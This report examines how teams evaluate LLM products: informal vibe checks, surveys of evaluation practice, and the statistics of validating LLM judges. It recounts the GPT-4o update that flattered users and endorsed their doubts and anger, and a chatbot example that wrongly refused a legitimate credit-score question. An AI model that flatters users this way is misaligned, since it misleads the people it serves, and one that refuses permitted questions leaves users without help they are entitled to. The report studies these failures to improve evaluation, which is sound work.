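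This would have helped the groundedness team by making people say in advance what they would do about a low score. It helps less with diagnosis, because a failed test tied to "the chatbot must not talk down to users" identifies only the requirement. The team still has to find out whether the prompt, the passages or the model caused the failure.

The second remedy is to keep lightweight records of what people noticed, what they changed and what happened, and to ask experts to explain why an output fails instead of just marking it wrong. The third is to change one thing at a time, measure the effect and then decide whether to keep the change.

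All three remedies are sensible and easy to try, but there is little evidence that they work. Van der Maden and colleagues say they drew the remedies from successful teams, but they don't define success or compare teams that used a remedy with teams that didn't. Two of the more persuasive details, weekly half-hour meetings to update criteria and a team that saved weeks by keeping evaluation records, appear only in the paper's recommendations, without a quotation.

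The participants whom the paper presents as examples to follow also had the problem. The engineer cited for having his evaluation tools ready early also asked how to "use the information to inform the decisions going forward". The data scientist with the safety method said that products get stuck with known issues that nobody will ever invest in fixing. The researcher with the quality markers sometimes found it easier to redo the whole thing. They may have adopted the remedies because they already had the problem, or the remedies may have only partly helped. Interviews at a single point in time can't show which explanation is right.

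Changing one thing at a time can also hide problems that arise only when changes are combined. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the early assessment that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have caused this behaviour. A team that tests changes one at a time should therefore also test them together.

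### Growing the test cases with the prompt

In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) propose a more specific way to connect a bad output with a change. They first interviewed five practitioners in Korean, for an hour each. The practitioners' products included a banking chatbot and a system for summarising call-centre conversations. The group is very small, but its accounts closely resemble those of van der Maden's participants.

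The five described revising prompts with no natural stopping point. When colleagues or early users found an unexpected case, the developer would add a rule to the prompt and look at a few outputs. One spent two months doing nothing but adjusting prompts. Accuracy rose, but the developer said that "at some point we just had to settle".

Developers had test cases, often as an informal list in a shared document. Some teams sorted theirs into easy, medium and hard. Others collected irrelevant questions, because bank customers ask a chatbot all sorts of things, or inputs that might lead the system to mention a client's competitors. But developers judged everyday changes by feel. At one company, three developers spent an hour or two sending about 100 queries between them, and settled on the prompt's wording if the results looked good. A hundred good replies are fair evidence of a low failure rate,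 but developers' queries may differ from customers', and a quick look can miss a mistake in a fluent reply. Another participant's team could arrange a proper human review only about once a month.

Lee and Kahng think the trouble is that developers treat the prompt and the test cases as separate things, revising one every few minutes and the other rarely. Their tool makes each failure change both. Their example is a bank's chatbot that should answer only financial questions:

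1. The tool invents questions that the current prompt may handle badly, such as how to manage a credit score while applying for jobs. The chatbot refuses, treating this as a question about employment, and the developer marks the refusal as wrong.
2. The developer gives a reason, either her own or one the tool suggests: questions about credit scores deserve an answer even if they mention a job.
3. The tool writes three similar questions, and the developer labels the replies to see whether her reason holds beyond the first case.
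4. The tool proposes a new line for the prompt, which she can edit or reject.
5. All the questions join the test set. The tool runs the new prompt on the whole set, and an LLM judge that has seen her earlier labels gives provisional verdicts for her to correct.

The developer thus has a record of the reason for each new line, which the repositories of prompt edits mostly lacked. She also finds out immediately if a new line breaks an earlier case. The procedure assumes that the prompt is what needs to change. If the chatbot had refused because the retrieval step found only documents about employment, the tool would still have suggested a new instruction.

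Lee and Kahng tested the tool on 16 university students with some background in AI. Each student spent ten minutes with the full tool writing a prompt to moderate either campus forum comments or restaurant reviews, and ten minutes on the other task with a plainer version. Afterwards the students labelled 20 real comments, and the researchers checked whether the model, following each student's prompt, agreed with that student. The average F1 score was 0.69 with the full tool and 0.56 with the plainer one, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.024). Students' test sets averaged 14 cases with the full tool and eight with the plainer one, while the number of prompt versions was about the same.

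The plainer version offered no invented cases, similar cases or suggested wording, so the experiment can't show which of these helped. A simulation with fixed rules in place of people gives some support to the middle steps. After one round, accuracy on real comments rose from 40 to 50 per cent with the reasons and similar cases, and to 43 per cent without them. But in a separate run of eight rounds, accuracy peaked at only 59 per cent, which is poor for a yes-or-no decision.

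The students also labelled the 20 comments just after using the tool. Since grading can change people's criteria, some of the better agreement may have come from students' judgments moving closer to the model's. A growing test set needs occasional regrading for the same reason. Its pass rate also doesn't estimate how often customers get a good answer, because the tool is designed to find hard cases.

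Lee and Kahng expect the method to work for open-ended text as well as moderation, but say it would need richer feedback than "correct" and "incorrect".

### Stopgap or necessary adaptation?

Even if the tool worked perfectly, the developer would still have to decide whether refusing the credit-score question was wrong. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that this kind of informal judgement is a necessary adaptation to language models, and that researchers should support it instead of replacing it. They contrast this with earlier work, which they say treats manual checking as a problem to solve with better metrics.

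Van der Maden and colleagues overstate the contrast. Their main example is *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (Zhou, Daumé and colleagues, 2022), which studied people building text-generation systems before ChatGPT. They quote a participant's remark about an "in-between phase" as if it described reliance on manual methods, but the participant was talking about automatic metrics, which people were borrowing from wherever they could find them. Zhou and colleagues did criticise manual reading, but mainly because practitioners rarely followed a method or reported what they had done. They asked practitioners to make the process explicit, which van der Maden's group also wants.

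Nahar and colleagues come closer to the stopgap view. They describe manual testing as laborious and report that teams have LLM judges check outputs first and people review the results. But one interviewee thought full automation was impossible because the work "requires us to keep our brain on".

Anthropic argues in its engineering guidance on testing agents that manual testing and intuition can work surprisingly well at first, but start to break down once the product is in use and growing. When users report that the agent feels worse after a change, the team can only guess and check.

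Much of the disagreement comes from conflating whether a person has to judge the outputs with whether that judgement may stay informal. The writing assistant's designer thought that a person had to judge them, but that the judgement could not stay entirely informal. Anthropic's warning is about teams with no repeatable tests, and her spreadsheet is a repeatable test of sorts.

Van der Maden and colleagues give four reasons why informal judgement persists:

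- General-purpose models don't fit a particular product's needs, and standard benchmarks don't reveal how badly.
- Outputs vary from run to run, and users legitimately disagree about which are good.
- Familiar metrics no longer point to a clear next step.
- New evaluation tools take too long to learn.

The last of the four arguments for keeping people involved could disappear with better tools. Variation between runs is a reason to measure more, because a program that runs each input 20 times handles it better than a person reading a few outputs. Legitimate disagreement is the best of the four arguments, since no metric can determine whose idea of "patronizing" should prevail. But it supports asking several people and recording what they say, and gives little support to relying on one developer's gut feeling.

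### What would count as evidence

OpenAI's account of its GPT-4o update describes a case, of a kind missing from the interviews, in which informal judgement and metrics disagreed and the outcome is known. Before the release, automated evaluations looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers, whose work OpenAI calls "vibe checks", said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it within days. It later concluded that the testers had noticed a problem the metrics missed.

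This is good evidence that vibe checks can detect problems that a well-funded set of metrics misses. But the testers' warning was vague. They hadn't named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about tone and style, so the warning had a results-actionability gap too. This is also a single case, which became public because the release failed, and we don't know how many good updates had also felt slightly off to somebody.

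OpenAI's response fits both sides of the dispute. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, so it could measure part of what the testers had sensed. It also committed to blocking future releases over qualitative warnings even when the metrics look good, because its tests would not catch everything. Vibe checks may become unnecessary for faults that people learn to measure, but still be needed for faults that nobody has identified.

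In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed users and analysed 40 public comparisons of models. They also concluded that people adapt both what they ask and how they judge the answer. To automate vibe checks, they built a program that rewrites benchmark coding problems for a described user and has LLM judges compare two models' answers from that user's point of view. If only one answer was correct, it won regardless of style.

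For a beginner, GPT-5.1 won 3 per cent of comparisons with a smaller OpenAI model on the original problems, 6 per cent after neutral rewording, and 77 per cent after the program had rewritten the problems for a beginner. For an advanced developer, rewriting reduced its win rate from 91 to 58 per cent. If these preferences are real, a general benchmark score can mislead a particular user, and it is reasonable for her to do a vibe check on her own tasks. But language models judged the comparisons, and when Itzhak and colleagues compared them with human graders, the results for the rewritten problems were inconclusive, so the shift may partly reflect the judging models' biases.

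The interviews are good evidence that practitioners rely on informal judgement and that many don't believe their metrics could replace it. But self-reports can't show whether informal judgement is necessary, because practitioners haven't seen what would have happened if they had used something else. People would also keep using vibe checks if these were merely quick and familiar, so finding the practice in several studies doesn't show that it is needed. Van der Maden and colleagues acknowledge that their view of the difficulties as fundamental rather than transitional partly reflects their own outlook.

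A company with frequent releases could collect better evidence. Before each release, testers would record whether they would ship it and why, without seeing the metrics. Months later, the company would compare the testers' verdicts and the metrics with complaints, withdrawals and independent reviews of real outputs. Suppose that eight of 40 updates turn out badly, the metrics catch five of them, and the testers catch two of the other three but also object to six good updates. Informal judgement would then have helped, but acting on it would have delayed the six good updates unnecessarily. The company could turn the testers' reasons into new tests and repeat the exercise on the next 40 updates. The result would favour the stopgap view if the testers then caught nothing that the metrics missed, and van der Maden's view if they kept finding new kinds of fault.

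## Surveys of how common each way of checking is

Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, 12 of whom described vibe checks, but interviews can't show how common a practice is. Surveys can estimate this, though the percentage depends on details that people tend to leave out when they quote it.

Suppose a survey asks developers whether they use "human evaluation". The developer of the call summariser ticks the box because she reads five summaries before each release. A medical software company that pays doctors to grade 500 outputs a month ticks the same box. If the organisers advertised the survey at a conference on evaluation, people who hardly test at all probably never saw it. If the question came in an optional second part, only people willing to carry on answered it.

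### What people trusted before ChatGPT

After 18 interviews, Zhou and colleagues surveyed 61 people who built or studied text-generation systems in the years before ChatGPT. Half of the 61 worked only in universities, and 77 per cent of respondents evaluated their systems partly to report results in a paper. The survey therefore describes researchers better than product teams.

Respondents said how often they used various methods and, separately, whether they agreed that each was a reliable way to assess their system.

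| Method | Often or always used it | Agreed it was reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic metrics such as BLEU | 85% | 50% |
| Reading outputs themselves | 77% | 71% |
| Paying online crowdworkers to judge | 34% | 56% |
| Evaluating in real use | 30% | 89% |

Respondents most often used automatic metrics, the method they trusted least, and least often used evaluation with real users, which they trusted most. Much of this is because automatic metrics cost little and reviewers of research papers expect them, and because a quarter of respondents had no plans to release their system to real users.

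Respondents did not have to choose between their own reading and automatic metrics, so the table does not show that 71 per cent trusted their own reading over the metrics. If the same people rated both, between 21 and 50 per cent called their own reading reliable but not the metrics.

Only 38 per cent of the people who regularly read outputs often or always followed a formal method, which the survey explained as something beyond "eyeballing", such as sorting outputs with a set of labels. That is about three in ten of all respondents, and even fewer described a method when asked. Informal checking was already normal among specialists before many software engineers began writing prompts.

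### Three figures from Microsoft

The Microsoft survey by Nahar and colleagues is closer to present-day product work, but three of its figures are easy to misquote. The paper prints each one beside a statement of a problem:

| Figure | Statement |
|---|---|
| 76.6% | Manual testing is common but laborious and inefficient |
| 46.5% | Teams tend to choose metrics ad hoc |
| 36.3% | Many teams lack proper evaluation mechanisms or evaluate inconsistently |

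Survey respondents rated whether they agreed with statements about challenges and how hard they found certain activities. The 76.6 per cent is therefore probably the share who reported manual effort as a problem. The share who test by hand could be higher, since some people may not mind doing it. The paper confuses this by once labelling the figure "adoption", in a sentence about respondents who mentioned spending manual effort. It doesn't include the survey question, which would show what the figure measures.

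The 36.3 per cent is the share of respondents who reported a lack of proper evaluation mechanisms. The other 63.7 per cent did not necessarily have good ones, because some may have been neutral or unsure. Some of the 46.5 per cent who agreed that people choose metrics ad hoc may have been thinking mainly of other teams.

The figures are more useful for ranking complaints within the survey. After manual effort, the most common complaint was that evaluations by language models are unreliable and often need several attempts (65.6 per cent). The least common of the 14 complaints with a percentage was the lack of a specification, which leaves people unable to agree on what counts as a bug (29.6 per cent). One interviewee had called this the hardest question of all. That may well have been true for that team, but most of the survey's respondents didn't report the problem, which an interview couldn't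 have shown.

### What people at Microsoft had tried

Nahar and colleagues also asked about 19 solutions from the interviews. For most of them, respondents could say they had tried the solution and would recommend it, had found it somewhat useful, or had not found it useful. The paper counts all three groups as having "adopted" the solution, including people who tried it once and gave it up.

| Solution | Had tried it | Tried it and found it not useful |
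|---|---|---|
| Wider software tests, including reliability | 61.0% | 0.7% |
| New measures of how users respond | 58.1% | 0.7% |
| Custom metrics, developed with experts | 57% | 2% |
| Combining subjective and mechanical measures | 54.4% | 0.7% |
| LLM judges for subjective qualities | 50.6% | 3.3% |
| Checks that accept a range of outputs | 43.3% | 0.7% |
| Comparing two versions on live users | 36.7% | 0% |
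| Clear rubrics and scoring rules | 33.8% | 0.7% |
| Automatic evaluation on a schedule | 29.6% | 0.7% |

Many of the 182 people whom the survey sent to its LLM questions seem to have skipped these particular ones. The repeated figure of 0.7 per cent matches one person in a group of roughly 140, whereas one person out of 182 would be 0.5 per cent and two would be 1.1 per cent.

Some of these solutions let teams check outputs without an answer key. One team that generated closing slides for presentations automatically counted the bullet points and measured sentence length, then separately assessed whether the source material supported the content. Another accepted any answer similar enough to one it already knew to be good.

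The new measures of user response are mostly indirect. Almost all the practitioners tracked whether users saw a feature, tried it and kept the result. Some teams counted how often the model apologised, taking apologies as a sign of weak answers. One team showed users an LLM judge's score and asked whether they agreed, which let the team find disagreements without reading private text. It also planned to measure how much users changed the generated text before using it. These signals are easy to collect and come from real use, but they can fail to reveal errors that users don't notice, such as a promise left out of a call summary.

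Hardly anyone rejected any of the solutions, so the survey is a poor guide to which work best. It counted "somewhat useful" as satisfied, and people may forget things they tried briefly. High satisfaction also doesn't show that a solution is reliable. Almost two thirds of respondents reported that evaluations by LLM judges were unreliable, but only 3.3 per cent had tried judges and found them not useful. These can both be true, because a judge that makes mistakes can still save time if a person checks its results. But more people complained about judges than had tried them, so unless different people answered the two questions, some were repeating what they had heard.

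The gap between the use of LLM judges and the use of rubrics is more worrying, because without a clear rubric much of the standard for judging comes from the model itself. If the same people answered both questions, at least 17 per cent of respondents had tried an LLM judge but had never tried clear rubrics and scoring rules.

The same study also shows how much a percentage depends on whether researchers count teams or individuals. Nine of the 12 product teams in the interviews (75 per cent) used LLM judges somewhere, compared with half of the individuals in the survey. A product team can contain several smaller teams and counts as a user if any of them has a judge, so only the survey figure indicates how likely a given developer is to have used one.

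### Thirty-one answers about deployed agents

The abstract of *Measuring Agents in Production* states that 74 per cent of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation. This figure comes from a question in an optional second part of Pan and colleagues' survey. Of the 86 respondents who described agents in live or pilot use, only 31 answered it.

Respondents were asked to tick every method in their current system that gave them confidence in the quality of its output. They didn't have to say which method mattered most, so the answers can't show that anyone depended primarily on people. The human methods were expert review, checking citations by hand, paying a crowd to judge, and red teaming, in which people try to provoke failures. A team whose only human check was occasional red teaming would count towards the 74 per cent.

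Model-based methods were the second most common group, at 52 per cent. The paper treats this as the share using LLM judges, but the group also includes other techniques, such as generating several answers to see whether they agree, so the share using LLM judges may be lower. Rule-based checks came third, at 42 per cent.

Another 39 per cent is the share who combined model-based and human methods. With 31 respondents, these percentages correspond to the following numbers of people:

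| | Model-based method | No model-based method |
|---|---|---|
| **Human method** | 12 | 11 |
| **No human method** | 4 | 4 |

Three quarters of those who used models to check outputs also used people. Human methods were more common than model-based ones in the survey because 11 people used only human methods and four used only model-based ones. If both kinds were equally common among all such teams, a split at least this uneven would still turn up about 12 per cent of the time. The 74 per cent figure for human checking has a margin of error from about 57 to 86 per cent, which doesn't account for who chose to respond. Human checking is clearly common, but the survey is weak evidence that it is more common than checking by models.

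The paper's 20 interviews give better evidence of how teams combine LLM judges with human review. Every interviewed team that used an LLM judge also had people review outputs. The judge gave each response a confidence score, and experts reviewed the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the rest.

In this procedure, only the random sample can reveal errors the judge is confident about. Suppose an insurance agent produces 1,000 answers and the judge is confident in 800. Experts read the other 200, plus a random 40 of the 800, and find two mistakes among the 40. That suggests about 40 mistakes among the 800, but because the sample is so small, the true number could be anywhere from about five to 135.

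Interviewees also said they kept people involved because some errors can't be detected quickly. A coding agent's work can be compiled and tested within minutes, but a team that automated insurance claims learned of errors only later, from consequences such as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with expected outputs and relied instead on user feedback, live comparisons and monitoring.

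More people answered the question on how they wrote prompts, which was in the main part of the survey. Of 53 respondents with deployed agents, 34 per cent wrote prompts by hand, 45 per cent did so with help from a language model, and only 9 per cent used an automatic optimiser. Optimisers and judges have both become easier to use since the survey closed in October 2025, so the shares using them may have risen.

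### How users try out models

Itzhak and colleagues surveyed a different population, mostly users choosing among models, although many were probably also developers. They asked people on social media how they try out AI models, and 51 volunteers replied, nearly all of them AI specialists or other technical people.

Of the 51, 82 per cent said they had "vibe-tested" a model. The survey defined this as judging a model informally by using it on one's own prompts or tasks, and included cases where people had done so unconsciously. Almost anyone who has tried two chatbots and kept one would meet that definition. The survey's title also named its subject, which would have attracted people already interested in it. The 82 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how many people test models deliberately.

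The answers about method are more informative:

- 73 per cent tried tasks from their own work, and 65 per cent compared outputs from different models.
- 39 per cent ran the same prompt again to see whether the result was stable.
- 10 per cent had a consistent set of prompts for testing a new model, while 51 per cent improvised.

Most of these technical users did not report repeating a test to see whether a good reply was luck. Improvised tests also make it hard to compare this month's model with last month's, unless the person also runs the new prompts on the old model.

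Two other results look stronger in the paper's summary than in the full answers. Eighty-six per cent of respondents had found a model that felt significantly better or worse than its benchmark scores suggested, but they were asked only whether this had ever happened, and half of respondents placed the usual match between their impressions and the benchmarks at 5 or 6 on a seven-point scale. The 83 per cent who "expressed interest" in an automated vibe test consist of 33 per cent who said yes and 51 per cent who said maybe.

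To see what people do in practice, the researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. Each had to name a model, describe at least one specific test and include a subjective judgement. In one, from Tom's Guide, a reviewer asked two models to explain the same thing to a non-technical reader, using cooking as the setting, and compared how clear and familiar the answers felt. Language models extracted such tests from the 40 reports, and the researchers checked the results. The team chose the reports for variety, so they show what kinds of test exist but not how common each is.

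Itzhak and colleagues used these sources to formally define vibe-testing as evaluation through interaction in which the evaluator adapts both the input and the criteria for judging the output. They list seven ways inputs vary, including the task, the assumed audience and how much the prompt leaves unsaid. They also list eleven aspects of judging outputs, ranging from correctness and clarity to whether the model goes against the user's instructions.

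This definition is narrower than the survey's because it requires people to adapt the criteria as well as the input. The survey's definition includes someone who tries a model on her own tasks but judges only whether the answers are correct, and this one doesn't. This definition is also wider, because it doesn't require the test to be informal. The writing assistant's designer, with her large spreadsheet of characters and marks, would qualify, and so would a program that followed the same steps.

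### Do personal tests change the winner?

The researchers' program for rewriting coding problems follows those steps. It turns a description of a user, such as a student with little Python experience, into two lists of preferences. The first guides how the program rewrites each problem. The second sets a weight from 1 to 5 for the LLM judges' verdicts on each of seven qualities.

Four invented users and four pairs of models made 16 contests on the main set of problems. Rewriting the problems for the user reversed a clear result in five contests and turned two near-ties into clear wins. In the other nine, the same model stayed ahead, though sometimes by a very different margin. The effect also depended on the models. For the beginner, rewriting raised GPT-5.1's win rate against the older GPT-4o from 9 to 94 per cent, while the larger of two Qwen models won 54 per cent of comparisons both before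 and after.

Much of the change comes from the rewritten prompts asking for more explanation, as one problem shows. The original asks in one sentence for a function that checks whether two numbers differ in a single binary digit. The beginner's version also asks for a plain explanation before each piece of code, a recap and some small experiments to try. The researchers read the answers and found that GPT-5.1 tended to answer the original problems briefly, whereas the smaller OpenAI model in one of the pairs wrote like a tutor. A judge acting for a beginner preferred the smaller model's answers, but GPT-5.1 also wrote like a tutor when the prompt asked for it.

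The original problems therefore partly tested each model's default style, which matters to people who type short requests into a chatbot. It matters less to developers whose templates already specify the style, and they should compare models using those templates.

Two gaps limit what the experiment can show about vibe checks on products. Only eight of the 32 comparisons that people graded used rewritten problems. Longer answers made those eight harder to grade, and agreement between people and the LLM judges on them was low. The program also ran automatic tests of correctness before it used the judge's taste. Call summaries have no such tests, so the result would depend much more on the judge's taste.

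### Similar percentages for different questions

Placed side by side, the main figures from the four surveys look like agreement that about three quarters of people check outputs by hand.

| Survey | Share | What they had in common | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 77% | Often or always read outputs during development | 61, mostly researchers |
| Nahar and colleagues | 76.6% | Reported manual effort as a problem | Up to 182 at Microsoft |
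| Pan and colleagues | 74% | Ticked at least one human method | 31 with deployed agents |
| Itzhak and colleagues | 82% | Had ever tried out a model informally | 51 volunteers, mostly technical |

The results are similar only by coincidence, since they come from four different questions. They can't show that manual checking stayed equally common as language models spread from research into products, or that it is equally common in all these groups.

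The surveys' figures are most comparable for LLM judges, because the Microsoft and agent surveys both asked people who build applications. About half of the Microsoft respondents had tried LLM judges, and at most about half of the agent survey's respondents had them in a current system. The first figure includes people who had stopped using judges, and the second includes other model-based methods, so we can say only that judges were common by 2025 but far from universal.

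Comparisons within one survey avoid some of these problems, since everyone saw the same wording. Pan and colleagues report that human checking was more common among deployed agents than among all the agents in their survey, including prototypes. This may be because teams add human checks when real users are at risk. But 31 of the 47 people who answered were describing deployed agents, so the difference depends on the other 16.

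A future survey could get closer to actual practice by asking developers about the last prompt change they released instead of their general habits. It could ask how many outputs a person read before the release, whether anyone had written down what counted as a good output, and whether anyone had checked the automatic grades. A developer who read five summaries and a company that paid doctors to grade 500 would then give different answers. Some people would misremember how many outputs were read, but a company could compare a sample of the answers with its logs.

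## Checking a judge when raters can reasonably disagree

Developers who check an automatic judge usually report how often its verdicts matched their own, but that percentage can be high even when the judge is useless.

### Why 90 per cent agreement can mean nothing

Suppose she grades 100 call summaries and fails ten of them. A judge that passes every summary agrees with her on 90 but finds none of the bad ones. Another judge fails six of the ten bad summaries and wrongly fails four good ones, so it agrees with her on 92 (6 bad and 86 good). The two judges' raw agreement differs by only two percentage points, even though the second finds most of the bad summaries.

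Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by luck if each kept their own pass rate but handed out the verdicts at random. With observed agreement p_o and chance agreement p_e, the formula is:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The developer passes 90 per cent of summaries. For the judge that passes everything, the agreement expected by chance (p_e) is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. The other judge also passes 90 per cent, so p_e is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56.

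| Judge | Bad summaries failed (of 10) | Good summaries failed (of 90) | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Selective | 6 | 4 | 92% | 0.56 |
| Strict | 9 | 9 | 90% | 0.59 |

The strict judge and the judge that passes everything have the same raw agreement but clearly different kappas. The strict and selective judges have nearly the same kappa, although they would suit different companies. The strict judge passes one bad summary instead of four, but it also wrongly fails five more good summaries, which somebody then has to recover. To choose between them, the developer needs coverage and the false failure rate, the two figures that EvalGen's report card showed.

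Kappa also depends on how common bad outputs are. If only 2 per cent of summaries were bad, the selective judge would still catch 60 per cent of them and wrongly fail about 4 per cent of the good ones, but its kappa would drop from 0.56 to 0.30. A team that improves its prompt may therefore see kappa fall even though the judge is as accurate as before.

### How many bad outputs the check contains

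If a product works fairly well, a random sample of its outputs will contain few bad ones. If one summary in ten is bad, 50 graded summaries will include about five bad ones. If the judge catches four of five, its observed catch rate is 80 per cent, but the exact 95 per cent interval runs from 28 to 99 per cent. The lower limit is the catch rate at which a judge would have a 2.5 per cent chance of catching four or more, and the upper limit is the rate at which it would have the same chance of catching four or fewer.

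| Bad outputs caught | 95% interval for the catch rate | Random outputs to grade if 10% are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 28% to 99% | about 50 |
| 16 of 20 | 56% to 94% | about 200 |
| 40 of 50 | 66% to 90% | about 500 |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% | about 1,000 |

Kappa is uncertain too. With 100 graded summaries, the selective judge's 0.56 has an interval from roughly 0.3 to 0.8.

Planting errors in good summaries takes less work, but a judge that catches all 20 planted errors could still have a true catch rate as low as 83 per cent for errors of that kind.

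Trying several judge prompts on the same few outputs makes the best one look better than it is. Suppose a developer tests ten judge prompts on a sample with five bad outputs, and each prompt catches 60 per cent of bad outputs on average. If the prompts' results were independent, there would be a 55 per cent chance that at least one prompt caught all five. The developer would naturally keep that prompt and expect it to catch nearly every bad output, although it misses four in ten.

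Researchers often leave out this kind of uncertainty as well. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of how people evaluate language models, cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks. Only 16 per cent of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

### When more than one grade is defensible

So far this report has treated the developer's own grades as correct. But if a summary leaves out "we'll look into it" and nobody has decided whether that counts as a promise, a careful grader could defend either a pass or a fail. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. Most grading forms hide it by making the grader pick one answer, which the paper calls a forced choice.

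They set out the mathematics in a longer preprint, which they first called *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. Every rater has a response set, which contains all the grades that she finds defensible. For a pass-or-fail question there are three possible sets: only pass, only fail, and both. The model has three main parts:

- θ lists the share of raters with each response set.
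- F is a table of probabilities. It gives the chance that a rater with a particular response set picks each grade when she may pick only one.
- O lists the share of raters who pick each grade, so that O = Fθ.

A fuller version, O = FEθ, adds another table, E, for careless errors. Raters who can defend only one grade pick it, so F matters only for raters who can defend both.

Evaluators normally see only O, and they can't tell from it which grades each person found defensible. Four "pass" grades and six "fail" grades could come from ten people who are firmly split, or from ten who all found both grades defensible and picked one more or less at random.

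The alternative is to let raters tick every grade they could defend. Ω lists the share of raters who tick each grade. These shares can add up to more than 100 per cent because some raters tick more than one.

### A case where the better judge changes

The preprint includes an example with two judges, Z and W. In the version here, ten people grade one call summary, and each judge grades it ten times because a model's verdict can vary between runs.

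| | Only pass defensible | Only fail defensible | Both defensible | Choice when both are | Forced choice (pass, fail) | All defensible grades (pass, fail) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 5 | 1 | Fail | 4, 6 | 5, 6 |
| Judge Z | 0 | 6 | 4 | Pass | 4, 6 | 4, 10 |
| Judge W | 4 | 5 | 1 | Pass | 5, 5 | 5, 6 |

With forced choices, Z looks perfect because its four passes and six fails match the people's grades exactly, while W is off by one. The preprint measures the gap with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of percentages are identical and grows as they become more different. It is 0 for Z and about 0.02 for W.

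When everyone ticks all the grades they could defend, W matches the people exactly. Z accepts a fail in all ten runs, although only six people would. The sum of squared differences is (0.4 − 0.5)² + (1.0 − 0.6)² = 0.17 for Z and 0 for W. (The preprint prints 0.01 for Z because of a slip in one entry, but the ranking is the same.)

Z's score was perfect only because two differences happened to cancel out. Z rated a fail as defensible far more often than people did, but it gave a "pass" whenever it rated both grades as defensible. These differences would matter if, for example, the company released a summary whenever at least half of readers could defend a pass. Five of the ten people could defend one here, so the company should release this summary. Relying on W would lead to the same decision, but relying on Z would lead the company to hold the summary back.

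### How much this matters in practice

Guerdan and colleagues tested the problem with nine commercial language models on 11 grading tasks, such as whether a summary is fluent or whether a sentence follows from an article. They chose the best judge by each of several measures of agreement, then checked how well it decided which outputs to block and how well it estimated the share of outputs with some property. Judges chosen by the usual forced-choice measures performed as much as 31 per cent worse than those chosen using response sets.

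The models differed a lot in how they handled a forced choice. Guerdan and colleagues took cases where a model had picked "not fluent" for a summary and checked whether it would also have accepted "fluent". Depending on the model, it would have done so in 10 to 53 per cent of cases. In the same task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one forced-choice measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Using GPT-3.5 Turbo instead would have added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

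The 31 per cent figure depends on an assumption about which other grades the human raters would have accepted, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers tried a range of values, based on what they had measured in the models. If people rarely find two grades defensible, the usual measures do less harm. One forced-choice measure, KL divergence from the people's grades to the judge's, stayed close to the new method until about 20 to 30 per cent of the people who picked the negative grade would also have accepted the positive one. Simple agreement and kappa did worse even below that level.

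The researchers also scored both jobs against response sets, which favours measures built on response sets. That is the right standard for a company that wants to block any reply a fair share of readers could reasonably call toxic. It is less suitable for a company that wants to predict which of two buttons its users will press, because pressing one of two buttons is a forced choice.

Their advice is cheap to follow, however:

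1. Where possible, add an option such as "maybe" and define when to use it, so that each response set has its own button.
2. Otherwise, let raters tick every grade they could defend, and compare those ticks with the judge's.
3. If a large set of forced choices already exists, collect both kinds of grade for a small part of it. In the experiments, 100 such items worked almost as well as complete data.
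4. If only forced choices are available, compare the full spread of people's grades with the judge's spread instead of comparing majority verdicts.

The extra button can also reduce the number of ratings needed. In simulations with 50 artificial judges, one rating per item with a fully defined set of options selected judges as good as those selected with three ratings per item without such a set. A developer working alone can't measure how a group would split, but she can use a third button to mark the summaries on which she could defend either grade. If most of the judge's disagreements with her are on those summaries, the criterion probably needs revision more than the judge does.

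### Four causes of disagreement

A third button records that a grade is uncertain, but not why. A grade can be uncertain for at least four reasons, and a remedy for one can be useless for another.

| Cause | Example from call summaries | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless error | The grader misses a promise in the last minute of the call | She changes her grade when someone points to the line | Second look, shorter sessions, several graders |
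| Ambiguous criterion | One grader counts "we'll look into it" as a promise and another doesn't | Each is consistent, and both would accept a ruling | Rewrite the criterion and add an example |
| Missing context | The agent offers "the usual credit", which may or may not be new | Both graders ask to see the contract | Supply the contract, or allow "can't tell" |
| Difference in values | The summary mentions that the customer was crying | They still disagree with the same facts and a clear criterion | Decide whose view applies, or report the views separately |

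*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* makes a related distinction but uses the words differently. In that paper, a task is "ambiguous" if it lacks the context needed to work out what the speaker meant, and "vague" if it relies on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype". "Ambiguous" there corresponds to missing context in the table, and "vague" corresponds to an ambiguous criterion.

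Teams often handle all four by taking a majority vote, which works well only for careless errors. If three graders independently make mistakes on 10 per cent of outputs each, the majority is wrong on only 2.8 per cent. But if 60 per cent of account managers want the crying mentioned and 40 per cent don't, the majority vote hides the minority's view, and a judge that agrees with the minority looks inaccurate.

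Careless errors by human graders may also matter less than people expect when a team is only choosing between judges. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, these errors changed the ranking of judges less than forced choices did, because every judge was compared with the same flawed grades. The errors did more harm when the researchers used the human grades to estimate how common a problem was, especially if graders tended to err in one direction.

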